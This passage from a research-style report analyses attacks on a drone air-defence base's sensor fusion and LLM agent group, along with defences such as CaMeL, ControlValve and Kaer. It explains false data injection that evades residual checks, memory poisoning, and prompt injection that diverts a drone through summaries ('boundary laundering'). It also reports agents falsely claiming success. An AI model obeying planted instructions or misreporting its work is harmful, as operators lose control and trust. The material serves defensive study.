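P is the square of the prediction's error and R is the square of the report's error. Suppose the filter predicts 2,972 metres and S1 reports 2,992 metres, each with an error of 30 metres. P and R are then equal, so K is 0.5 and the new estimate is 2,982 metres.

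A residual is the difference between a sensor's report and the value expected from the estimate. A large residual suggests a faulty sensor. *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature* (2024) describes this check aboard a single drone, whose software raises an alarm and rejects a sensor when its residual is too high.

A compromised S2 can exploit each of these rules while the fusion service follows them correctly.

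| Effect on the track list | What S2 reports | Rule the fusion service follows |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a track | An aircraft that isn't there, moving at a believable speed | Open a track for an unmatched report and confirm it after repeated sightings |
| Moves a track | A real aircraft, shifted slightly to one side each time | Move the estimate towards each matching report |
| Merges two tracks | Positions between two aircraft that are flying close together | Treat reports within one another's errors as one object |
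| Deletes a track | Empty sky where an aircraft is flying | Drop a track when members that should see the object don't |

A merged track might lead the commander to launch one interceptor at two aircraft. Deleting an object from the shared picture is difficult when other members can see it. When Hallyburton and Pajic made one of four simulated sensors hide two objects, the shared picture barely changed, because the other sensors still reported them. The base would have no such protection if S2 were the only drone watching that part of the sky.

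### A sensor that overstates its accuracy

The fusion service gives more weight to accurate sensors, but it often learns how accurate a sensor is from the sensor itself. Suppose three honest sensors each report an aircraft at 10 km with a standard deviation (typical error) of 0.1 km. A compromised sensor reports 12 km and claims a standard deviation of 0.01 km. With the same weighting as in the base example, each honest sensor has a weight of 1/0.1² = 100 and the compromised one a weight of 1/0.01² = 10,000. The combined distance is

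(3 × 100 × 10 + 10,000 × 12) / (300 + 10,000) ≈ 11.94 km.

The service also calculates that this answer is accurate to about 10 metres, when it is wrong by 1.94 km.

A residual check would detect such a crude false report, since each honest report is now 19 times its stated error away from the combined answer. Identifying which report is false takes more care. The honest reports are 1.94 km from the combined answer and the false one is only 0.06 km from it, so a rule that discards the most distant report would remove an honest one.

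The median, the middle value when the reports are put in order, ignores claimed accuracy. With four reports it is the average of the middle two, which gives 10 km here. When all four sensors are uncompromised and equally accurate, using the median instead of the average raises the typical error from 50 metres to about 55. In large groups the increase approaches 25%, assuming the errors follow the usual bell curve.

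The median loses more accuracy when one sensor is much better than the others. If the fourth sensor were an uncompromised radar with an error of 10 metres, the weighted average would be accurate to about 10 metres and the median to only about 40 metres. The median also fails if the attacker controls two of the four sensors, since reports of 10, 10, 12 and 12 km have a median of 11 km.

Designers can instead limit how much accuracy a sensor may claim, based on their own tests of that type of sensor. If no sensor may claim an error below 0.1 km, the four reports have equal weight and the answer is 10.5 km. This keeps the benefit of good sensors that the designers have tested, but the liar still moves the answer by half a kilometre. W-MSR, the discarding rule from the previous section, would remove the 12 km report.

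### False data that passes the residual test

An attacker who controls several sensors can change their readings together so that they remain consistent with each other. Liu, Ning and Reiter worked out when this succeeds against power grid meters in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009). The mathematics also applies to other systems that estimate unknown quantities from more measurements than they need.

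Write the measurements as a list z and the unknown quantities as a list x. In a linear system,

z = Hx + e,

where the matrix H describes how each measurement depends on each unknown, and e contains the measurement errors. The service calculates the estimate x̂ that best fits the measurements, then raises an alarm if the residual z − Hx̂ is too large.

Now the attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the measurements. Suppose that a = Hc, where c is the error the attacker wants in the estimate. The false measurements are then exactly what the sensors would have reported if the true state had been x + c. The estimate shifts to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

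(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The residual hasn't changed, so if the original measurements passed the test, the false ones pass too. Making the test stricter doesn't help, because it would reject the original measurements just as often.

In a small example, aircraft A is 5 km from the base and aircraft B is 8 km away, directly behind A.

| Drone | What it measures | Honest reading (km) | Only S2 lies | S2 and S3 lie together |
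|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Distance to A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| S2 | Distance to B | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| S3 | Gap between A and B | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| S4 | Distance to A | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When only S2 sends a false reading, the readings conflict, because B can't be at 10 km if it is 3 km behind A. When S2 and S3 both send false readings, all four readings are consistent with B being at 10 km. The readings from S1 and S4 are genuine, but neither measures anything about B.

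The attacker must know H, including what each sensor measures and from where, and must be able to alter the right readings. In the extended version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that both the knowledge and the access are hard to get in a power grid. The grid's configuration changes often and is normally available only in guarded control centres, and many meters are in protected buildings. An attacker who has captured a drone may find it easier, since the drone's normal work can include receiving the other drones' positions.

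With m measurements and n unknowns, an attacker who controls more than m − n of the measurements can always find a false list that passes. In the example, that means any three of the four drones, although two are enough if they are S2 and S3. In large systems, a much smaller share can be enough. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues usually needed to alter only 10 to put a chosen error into one quantity. They used a simplified linear model and caution that the effect on a large real grid may be limited and that experienced operators might notice something odd.

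Sensors that the attacker can't alter defeat the attack if there are enough of them in the right places. Their entries in a must be zero, which restricts the errors the attacker can introduce. If S1 and S2 are protected, the attacker can't shift A or B. Protecting S1 and S4 would secure A twice and leave B exposed. The protected sensors must therefore be able to determine every quantity that matters on their own. A separate ground radar that tracks B over its own link would also expose the false data in the table, unless the attacker could alter the radar's readings too.

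### One report counted several times

A single compromised drone can also appear to be several independent sources through double counting. Suppose S2 sends a report to the base and to S4, which merges the report into its own estimate and forwards the result. The base then receives S2's information twice and may treat the second copy as independent confirmation.

If S2's report has an error of 30 metres and the service counts it four times as independent evidence, the service calculates an error of 30/√4 = 15 metres, although it has no new information. This can happen without an attacker. *State Estimation* (2026) describes connected robots that pass their estimates back and forth, each combining the other's estimate with its own as if the two were independent. The textbook calls this circular reasoning because each robot becomes more confident after receiving its own information back.

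An exact solution would subtract the information two estimates share before combining them. *Distributed Fusion with Multi-Bernoulli Filter based on Generalized Covariance Intersection* (2016) explains that this is often impractical because the shared information can be difficult to calculate. Two sensors tracking the same aircraft also have related errors, even if they never exchange messages, because an unexpected turn throws off both predictions.

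*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that members send their residuals and the associated errors where possible, since these are closer to independent than complete estimates are. Otherwise the service can use covariance intersection, which combines estimates safely without knowing how they are related. For a single distance, the combined squared error P follows

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂,

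where P₁ and P₂ are the squared errors of the two estimates and ω is a number between zero and one, chosen to make P as small as possible. Two copies of a report with an error of 30 metres give a combined error of 30 metres, so repetition adds no confidence. The price is that real confirmation adds none either in this simple case. S1 and S2, with independent errors of 30 and 60 metres, give 30 metres instead of the 27 that ordinary weighting gives. The method loses less when the sensors complement each other, for example when one measures distance well and the other direction.

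Covariance intersection doesn't protect against a sensor that overstates its accuracy. For a single distance, it picks the report with the smallest stated error, so in the 10 km example it would give 12 km, slightly worse than the ordinary weighted average. The service therefore has to cap each sensor's stated accuracy before it applies the method. A provenance record showing where each report came from would deal with repetition more directly, by letting the service count each original report once.

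### Experiments with vehicles that share perception

Most of the experimental evidence comes from connected cars, which can share sensor data so that one car can learn about an obstacle only another can see. The cars have no coordinating agent, but each combines other cars' reports, which it can't fully check.

Early attacks invented objects or removed real ones. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) countered them by having each vehicle share a map of free and occupied space. In a real-world case study, a second car identified an invented object when it was 15 metres from the victim. In another scenario, the check warned of a removed vehicle 2.1 seconds before a potential collision. All the warnings came at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking.

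Such checks look for large contradictions, so *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) tests small ones. The attacker controls one car with a valid identity and shifts the apparent position of a real vehicle nearby. The cars share processed sensor data rather than finished positions, so the attacker's changes must still work after they are combined with unaltered data from other cars. In 75% to 94% of single-frame tests, the victim's software placed the vehicle close to where the attacker wanted it.

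The harm comes from repeating the shift. In driving scenarios, the attacker shifted the vehicle's apparent position by at most half a metre per frame, for three frames. The victim's tracking software treated the shifts as real movement, and its prediction software extended that movement into a false lane change. On simulated traffic data, the victim predicted that the other vehicle would come within 3 metres, close enough to trigger emergency braking, in 19% to 50% of scenarios, depending on the software and the attacker's knowledge of it.

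The attack was much weaker on data recorded from real vehicles, where the rate was only 7% to 11% across about 45 scenarios. In a separate simulation where the victim could react, it braked unnecessarily in 9 of 12 cases. When the attacker hid a vehicle's approach, collision risk rose in 4 of 10 cases. These results show that the mechanism works, but there are too few cases to estimate how often it would.

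Zhang and colleagues also compared defences, setting each one to flag 5% of clean cases by mistake.

| Defence | Larger shifts, simulated data | Small shifts in driving scenarios, simulated data | Small shifts in driving scenarios, real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing maps of free and occupied space | 47–73% detected | 5–13% | 6–7% |
| Comparing all the data each vehicle shares (two methods) | 7–10% | 5–9% | 4–6% |
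| Their own check, which examines only objects that affect safety | 96–99% | 58–84% | 49–53% |

Comparing all the shared data barely beats chance because the attacker changes less than 0.04% of it. The new check does better by focusing on the few objects that could cause an accident. But it mainly detects the amplification the attacker uses to make the false data outweigh the honest data. Without amplification, the attack still succeeded in 42% to 68% of single-frame tests on simulated data, and the check caught only 9% to 15% of those attempts. A 5% false-alarm rate may also be too high for continuous use. Applied to every frame at ten frames a second, it would mean a false alarm about every two seconds.

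Adding honest cars reduced the attack's accuracy only slightly, and adding a second attacker helped the attack more than adding a third. *GLST* (2026) also found that several malicious vehicles injecting data together sharply reduced detection accuracy. Many defences assume that a vehicle can at least trust its own sensors. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) lets the attacker alter the receiving vehicle's data too, which is closer to the situation of a drone infected with malware.

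Hallyburton and Pajic's system, MATE, instead learns how far to trust each sensor. It compares what a sensor reports with what the sensor should have been able to see, allowing for buildings and vehicles in the way. A sensor loses trust quickly when its reports conflict with the others and regains it slowly. The service then multiplies K, the factor that decides how far a report moves the estimate, by the sensor's trust. In the 10 km example, the compromised sensor's report would normally move the honest estimate by 1.94 km. With the sensor's trust at 0.1, the estimate would move by about 0.19 km.

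In simulated city intersections with four sensors, trust weighting removed 94% of the error that one sensor caused by reporting false objects. With two of the four sensors compromised, it removed 76% on average. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that coordinated attackers could confirm one another's false objects, and that the method can't assess an object that only one sensor detects. It also needs time to observe a sensor's false reports, so an S2 that reports accurately until the night of a raid starts that night with full trust.

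### Experiments with drones

*Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Yan, Kashima and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem much like the base's, which is how to estimate the risk that an unknown drone will enter a restricted zone when an attacker may be altering one of the sensors. The vulnerable sensor reports five times a second, while a protected but noisier one reports once a second.

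Only the protected sensor updates the running estimate. Even when no alarm has sounded, the system uses the vulnerable sensor to work out the greatest risk across all the false offsets the attacker might have added. Yan and colleagues flew a small quadrotor in an arena 2 metres across and ran most of their comparisons in simulation.

When the system kept attacked readings out of its running estimate, its range of possible offsets contained the true offset at least 99.1% of the time. This fell to 52.6% in the hardest test when those readings also updated the estimate, because each false reading distorted the prediction the system used to judge the next one.

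The study also shows that the absence of an alarm proves little. When no alarm sounded, a method that allowed for attacks only after an alarm underestimated the risk in 28.1% of cases, compared with 0.0055% for the new method. These figures include even tiny underestimates. In a separate simulated test, the alarm-only method underestimated the risk by more than one percentage point in 2.2% of cases, and the new method never did.

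The approach needs a realistic limit on how far an attacker can shift a reading, and these tests set it at 18 millimetres. Without a limit, the calculated risk is the same whatever the vulnerable sensor reports, so the sensor is of no use. A military designer may struggle to set a limit for a drone whose software an enemy controls, since that drone can report any position.

In some swarms, drones copy their neighbours, which helps an attacker. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks*, modelled a swarm deciding whether a target is present. Honest drones sometimes adopt a neighbour's behaviour, so malicious drones can gradually cause them to send false reports too. In the model, false reports can become the majority if the malicious drones lie more than half the time, however few of them there are.

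Majority voting then fails completely. So does weighting drones by reputation, because the system judges each drone against the group's decision and so rewards those that agree with the false reports. Ren and colleagues' alternative predicts how far the false reports will have spread and interprets each report accordingly. It was almost 100% accurate in simulation, and stayed above 99% when its assumed parameters were off by up to 20%. But the method inverts reports when it predicts that most are false, so it could do harm if the designers badly misjudge the attackers. The results don't cover swarms in which drones only average their neighbours' reports.

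The shared picture includes friendly drones too, and an attacker can disturb the group by giving one of them a false position. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) shows that sending one drone fake satellite-navigation signals makes it drift off course, which causes other drones to change course. These other drones receive genuine signals, so checking their signals for fakes doesn't reveal the attack.

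### Summaries and memories

Groups that use language models also share text, such as summaries and saved notes, but the fusion service's tests don't work on text. The planted note from the earlier example, that slow objects from the north are usually birds, has no stated error, so the service has nothing to weight it by. The note also predicts no particular reading, so there is no residual to check.

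A false position also goes out of date within seconds, but a saved note may influence every later mission. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that a single false entry can have a long-term effect on an agent's behaviour, and that agents which save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. Existing defences against prompt injection did not cover these attacks.

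*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Malicious outside content caused them to save invented facts about the user, which they could retrieve and use after the original content was gone. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) tracked false information through 155 multi-session tasks. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, though the effect on later behaviour varied considerably between systems.

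Some earlier evidence is less realistic. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises studies in which the attacker already has direct access to the memory or the user's account. In another study, the attack required the agent to save the same malicious text hundreds of times, which a system that removes duplicates would prevent. The newer experiments avoid some of these problems, but they tested assistants and software agents, and none involved a military group.

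*Hidden in Memory* found that instructing a model to be careful about what it remembers gave inconsistent results. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity worked better, ranking a poisoned example as more suspicious than a clean one 93% to 99% of the time. This is the nearest thing to a residual test for text, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a buyer of a commercial model may not have. Classifiers also became less accurate when transferred to a different model.

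At the base, operators could treat the note about birds as a prediction and compare it with what the drones later find. But once the coordinating agent accepts the note, it stops sending drones to look, so no contrary evidence arrives. It would have to keep inspecting some of the slow northern objects at random, which would use battery and reduce coverage elsewhere. If it inspected one in five, it would still miss a particular attack drone four times out of five, but over many nights the operators would learn whether the objects were birds. If the note turned out to be false, they would also have to find the summaries and plans that other agents had based on it to restore a clean state.

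## Limiting what a compromised component can do

Tests for false data will miss some of it, and a planted note can stay in an agent's memory for weeks before anyone finds it. Designers can therefore also restrict what each agent can do, which limits the harm from an attack nobody has noticed. Ordinary software around the language model has to enforce these restrictions, because a model that an attacker has persuaded to break a rule can't be relied on to enforce it.

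### Identity and short-lived keys

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, cyber security agencies from five countries recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and keeping a registry of approved identities. Agents in the group then refuse requests from any agent or key that isn't in the registry. The agencies also recommend using credentials that expire when a job ends and requiring agents to prove their identity again before every privileged request.

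These measures stop impersonation. If S2 gets a new key before each flight, an enemy who recovers its wreckage the next morning cannot use the old one, even if nobody noticed the loss. But malware on S2 can use the key for the whole flight. Shorter key lifetimes reduce this period, but a drone must contact the base to renew its key. If keys lasted five minutes, an enemy who jammed the links for five minutes would lock out every uncompromised drone.

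The agencies also suggest having agents prove that they are running unmodified code. This could expose malware on S2 but would not expose planted text, which changes what the coordinating agent reads but not its code.

### Signatures and provenance

Signatures stop an attacker from forging or altering messages, but a deceived agent can still sign a misleading summary with its genuine key, as S3's false errand showed.

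In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attach a provenance record to each message, naming the agent that sent it, the task that produced it, and the earlier contributors. This record could have shown the coordinating agent that the line about the northern sector came from an outside post. Ordinary software has to keep the record, as it does the source field in a fixed message format. The software can track which documents the model opened but not which one a particular sentence came from, so it has to mark the whole summary as coming partly from outside.

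The group then needs a rule for marked summaries. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies Biba's 1977 rule, under which a component that has read untrusted data may not authorise an action that requires trusted data. Applied strictly, this rule would bar the coordinating agent from moving drones as soon as it read its first summary of an outside post.

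### Least privilege outside the model

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) puts a gateway between the agents and their tools. For each subtask, the coordinating software specifies which agent is active and which tools that agent may use. The gateway forwards a call only if both the agent and the tool match, and it refuses every call from an agent that has finished. Nothing an agent writes can change the list of permitted tools. At the base, a gateway like this would refuse a launch request from S2, however S2 worded it.

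The gateway doesn't stop an agent from misusing the tools its task requires. *Kaer*'s gateway doesn't inspect the contents of permitted calls. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) similarly points out that fixed access rules can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved destination but not from sharing too much with an approved one.

Delegation needs its own rule, because a component with few permissions may ask a more powerful one to act for it, as the user did with Hardy's compiler. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) limits a chain of calls to the tools that every agent in the chain may use:

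T(path) = T₀ ∩ T₁ ∩ … ∩ Tₖ,

where Tᵢ is the set of tools open to agent i. If any agent in the chain needs approval for an action, evidence of that approval must accompany the chain. Suppose the document agent asks the coordinating agent to move S3. The document agent has no permission to move drones, so the software refuses.

This rule would not stop the order to S3, because the document agent made no calls itself. The coordinating agent called it, read the answer, and then called S3, so the document agent isn't in the chain of calls that led to the order. To catch the order, the software would also have to treat every agent whose output influenced it as part of the chain, which requires a provenance record.

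### CaMeL: separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions. It writes a short program containing every tool call the task might need.
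2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the results of the calls in variables that the planning model never sees.
3. When the task requires understanding a text, for example to summarise it, the program passes the text to a second model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks this against a security policy, which might forbid sending private data to someone with no right to see it.

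A planted instruction can therefore distort the second model's summary, but it can't add a tool call to the program.

The original evaluation of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as handling email and bank payments, with instructions planted in the data. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and that no attack of the kind it targets succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text, which raises cost and probably delay.

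At the base, the planning model might write a program that reads the track list and sends the nearest drone towards each unknown object. No outside post could then move a drone. But a useful program would probably act on reports too, with a line such as "if the summary lists an overdue check, send the nearest drone". The attacker's post makes that condition true, and the program sends S3 north. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. CaMeL permits it because the planning model wrote the branch before it could have seen any untrusted data.

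CaMeL is also not designed to prevent harm from misleading text that a person reads, such as a false summary on the commander's display. The CaMeL paper demonstrates ways to leak information past the interpreter.

### Separately protected agents can still fail together

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a group of three GPT-5.2 agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. A user asked the group to send a colleague a Slack message summarising job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

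The attack did not change the programs that the database agent and the coordinating agent followed. But the coordinating agent's program pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole message as its user's request and added the email to its program. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that CaMeL's guarantee fails in any tree of two or more agents with at least one tool that returns untrusted data, if some user request would lead one agent to pass a tool's result to another agent. That condition is easy to meet, since agents form groups largely to pass results to one another.

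The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction field and a data field. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction field but has no access to the data field, which holds values obtained from tools. The sender's interpreter is supposed to reject any message whose instruction field depends on a tool's output, but it still misses some indirect dependencies.

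The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Boundary laundering accounted for every success against separate CaMeLs, but there were only about nine in more than 4,700 attacks. No attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without a defence, so the test can't show whether multi-CaMeL adds any protection for that model.

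The loss of usefulness was larger than in the original evaluation. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Most failures on the two benchmarks happened because the program was set before any data arrived. In several runs, an agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a nearby date or machine instead, and the program sometimes continued with it. A base that asked for images of the northern sector and received images of the eastern one could also continue with the wrong data.

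### ControlValve: permitted sequences of calls

ControlValve, which Jha and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts the order in which agents may call one another. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes its two stages. Before the task starts, a language model given only trusted information draws up a graph of permitted calls and writes plain-language rules for each one. While the task runs, ordinary software checks every call against the graph, and a language model then judges whether the call obeys the rules. According to Mallick and colleagues, if a check fails, ControlValve looks for another agent that the graph allows.

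At the base, the graph could let the coordinating agent call a sensor drone but never an interceptor. A rule could add that a drone may leave its sector only to inspect an object on the track list. That rule would have stopped S3 from leaving for the supposed overdue check, which didn't involve any object on the list. But the planning model has to generate this rule, and if the rules it writes are too loose, the gap stays open for the whole task.

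Mallick and colleagues tested ControlValve, using its creators' code, on three 2026 models. They gave a team of six agents 14 tasks in which an unexpected obstacle, such as a broken document reader, forced a change of plan. The attacker fully controlled the agent that read files. Each system faced 820 attacks per model and attempted the tasks 70 times without an attacker. The first figure in each cell is the share of attacks that failed, and the second is the share of tasks completed without an attacker.

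| System | GPT-5.6-Sol | GPT-5.6-Terra | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, no added defence | 35.0% / 91.4% | 47.8% / 78.6% | 50.1% / 84.3% |
| ControlValve, graph only | 42.2% / 75.7% | 59.1% / 68.6% | 60.2% / 55.7% |
| ControlValve, graph and rules | 69.8% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 34.3% | 78.7% / 54.3% |
| Kaer | 92.3% / 64.3% | 88.0% / 65.7% | 79.9% / 41.4% |

The graph stopped fairly few attacks. The rules stopped more, but a language model enforces them, and on the two GPT models they also blocked a lot of legitimate work. With GPT-5.6-Sol, attackers never got past the full version of ControlValve to delete a database collection or run an encryption script. But they made the group finish early in 59% of attempts and leave out a necessary agent in 80%. The graph restricts which calls are allowed but doesn't require any of them. At the base, the designers would also have to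 list the steps that the coordinating agent can't skip, such as a second look at an unknown object.

Mallick and colleagues built a rival system and chose tasks that require the plan to change, and ControlValve is poorly suited to such tasks. Its drawbacks may be smaller for routine work.

The Kaer system lets a failing agent report only a reason from a fixed list, such as "information not found". The planner never reads the agent's own words. It can repair the plan only through seven fixed operations, and ordinary software checks the repaired plan against the task's permissions. An attacker can still choose a false reason, or do no work and report success. Falsely reporting success was the most effective attack on Kaer with GPT-5.6-Sol, with a 34% success rate. Adding a language model to check the agents' outputs raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8% on both GPT models.

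### A separate check before launch

Nobody can undo an interceptor launch, so the check before it should not depend on the coordinating agent. The five countries' agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. They also want authorised commands to carry a cryptographic signature.

At the base, a small program on the launch rail could block a launch unless the commander had signed an approval for that specific track and interceptor in the last 20 seconds. The program doesn't need a language model, so planted text can't manipulate it. A hijacked coordinating agent also couldn't reuse last night's approval.

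The program would still permit a launch at an aircraft that doesn't exist if S2 had put a false track on the list and the commander believed it. An independent check needs evidence that doesn't pass through the fusion service, such as a ground radar with its own link. The designers have to decide before the raid whether, if the enemy jams the radar, the program should block a launch that may be necessary or allow one without that evidence.

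### Paul and Nandy's test of combined defences

Each measure has gaps, and the best-known way to deal with them is to use several measures together. Paul and Nandy tested this on a group of six agents that analysed financial documents, with one each for coordination, retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They attacked the group in 14 ways, using 50 malicious texts, or payloads, for each. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role.

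Three of the attacks used the user's input to override the coordinating agent's instructions, imitate system text, or redefine the task partway through. Four came through tools, in poisoned documents, replies from outside services, altered data formats and tool descriptions. Another four used messages between agents. They hid instructions in a reply, used long messages to push the receiver's standing instructions out of its working text, imitated system messages, or drew in agents that had no part in the task. The last three made the coordinating agent send work to the wrong agent, combine results wrongly, or fail to stop. Poisoned documents worked most often, at 48%, and redefining the task least often, at 16%. Four of the six agents were vulnerable to at least one attack, despite instructions to refuse unauthorised requests.

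The researchers then added four defences: signatures with provenance records, filters on every message entering or leaving an agent, tool access restricted by role, and a monitor for unusual communication. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Route of attack | No added defence | Signatures and provenance | Filters | Restricted tools | Monitor | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
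| User input (3 attacks) | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% |
| Tool results (4) | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents (4) | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Coordinating agent's decisions (3) | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that overall success fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. The second number doesn't match their table. Weighting each row by its number of attacks gives 31.2% for the undefended system, as reported, but for all four defences it gives

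(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%.

Some of the rates are also impossible with 50 payloads per attack and one run each. Four attacks make 200 payloads, so the overall rate must be a multiple of 0.5%, which rules out 4.6%. The results may come from more runs than the paper describes. The decimal places mean little either way, but the defences helped a great deal.

The drop from 31% to 2.8% for messages between agents is hard to explain. Paul and Nandy attribute it to signatures, which injected instructions can't forge. But the attacker in their study controls only what agents read, as in S3's errand, and an agent that repeats planted text signs the message with its own valid key. The provenance records may account for part of the drop, but the paper doesn't test them separately.

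The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and each reported attack rate is the highest of the three. More importantly, the researchers refined the payloads until they got past the agents' original instructions, but did not refine them again to get past the four defences, so the defences look better than they would against an attacker who knew about them. The defences added 225 milliseconds to a workflow of 15 messages, a delay the base could tolerate even with only 75 seconds. The filters also wrongly flagged 2.3% of legitimate content. The paper doesn't report how many legitimate tasks the defended group completed, so we can't compare the defences' effect on task completion with CaMeL's or ControlValve's.

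### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues designed new attacks against 12 published defences that tried to recognise malicious text or make the model resist it. The original papers reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defences, but according to Narisetty and colleagues, the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Repeated attempts also help attackers, and an attacker with an account on a public feed can easily make a hundred. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

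Paul and Nandy's filters and monitor depend on recognising an attack, so they are the parts most likely to fail. When attacks came through tool results, signatures alone had no effect, and 34% of attacks still succeeded when tools were restricted. Most of the protection against these attacks therefore seems to come from the filters, and S3's errand used the same route.

Measures that check actions against fixed rules may be harder to defeat because they have no model for an attacker to manipulate. Narisetty and colleagues tested this on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its inputs. A language model writes Progent's rules and can update them, so the researchers targeted that model by presenting the malicious action as a routine step. The attack success rate was 25.8% without Progent, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% when the attack targeted the model that writes the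 rules.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The test used one handwritten attack on one small model, and the gentler wording may simply have made the agent less likely to obey. The researchers work for a security company that is building on this approach, and nobody has peer-reviewed the results. The share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. Narisetty and colleagues say the next attack to test is one that, like S3's errand, uses only actions the agent has permission to take.

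### New permissions for the base

The base can combine these measures by changing what each component may do. The changes below are illustrative.

| Component | Permission now | Permission after the change | Attack that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drones | Submit reports with a long-lasting key | Submit reports with a key for one flight, and claim no more accuracy than tests have shown | False reports during the flight |
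| Document agent | Send a prose summary to the coordinating agent | Send data with its sources attached, never instructions | A false sighting in a valid format |
| Coordinating agent | Move any sensor drone | Move a drone only if another covers its sector, or to inspect an object that two drones have reported | A bad choice within these limits |
| Launch rail | Fire after the permission service confirms the commander's approval | Fire only with a fresh signed approval for one track, and a radar contact from a separate link | A decoy that fools the drones, the radar and the commander |

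The change to the coordinating agent does the most to keep S3 from being diverted north. The permission service would refuse to send S3 there until another drone had taken over S3's sector, whatever the summary contained. The exception for objects that two drones have reported lets S3 take a closer look at a real intruder. Requiring two drones stops a compromised S2 from drawing S3 away alone by inventing a track.

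The rule will sometimes be wrong. If only one drone can see an attacker, the coordinating agent can't send another to confirm it without a person's permission. The commander could approve exceptions, but each request takes up some of the 75 seconds, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who have to approve too many requests stop examining them.

### Official advice and military plans

US defence policy already requires some of these measures. The Pentagon's 2022 Zero Trust Strategy set a deadline of the end of fiscal year 2027 for a baseline level of zero trust, a design in which software checks every request, wherever on the network it comes from. Done properly, these checks would fix the flaw described in the NGC2 memo, which let any authorised user reach everything. They wouldn't necessarily stop S3's errand, because each request came from the right member with the right permission.

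In *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network*, Finch argues that zero trust should cover content as well as identity, so that the military treats all incoming data as untrusted until it has been verified. He is writing about CJADC2, the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and forces across all the services. Finch works for Everfox, a security company, and recommends technology for moving data safely between networks of different classification. This technology can check a file's format and origin, but can't reliably detect a disguised instruction in it.

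Finch also describes the AI security provisions of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. They require the department to secure its AI models and their training data. These provisions address attacks on the models themselves, but an attacker can misdirect a group without touching the models or the data. The model in S3's errand, for example, could be unmodified and trained on clean data.

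The guidance from the Five Eyes cyber agencies, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is more cautious. The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies tell organisations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They address governments as well as companies, and acknowledge that AI agents already operate in the defence sector.

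One of the agencies behind this advice, the US National Security Agency, belongs to the Department of War. Eight weeks after the advice was issued, the department launched Agent Network for battle management and targeting. The agents' task is sensitive because they search intelligence systems for possible targets, though the department could argue that an agent which only prepares options is low-risk because a commander makes the decision.

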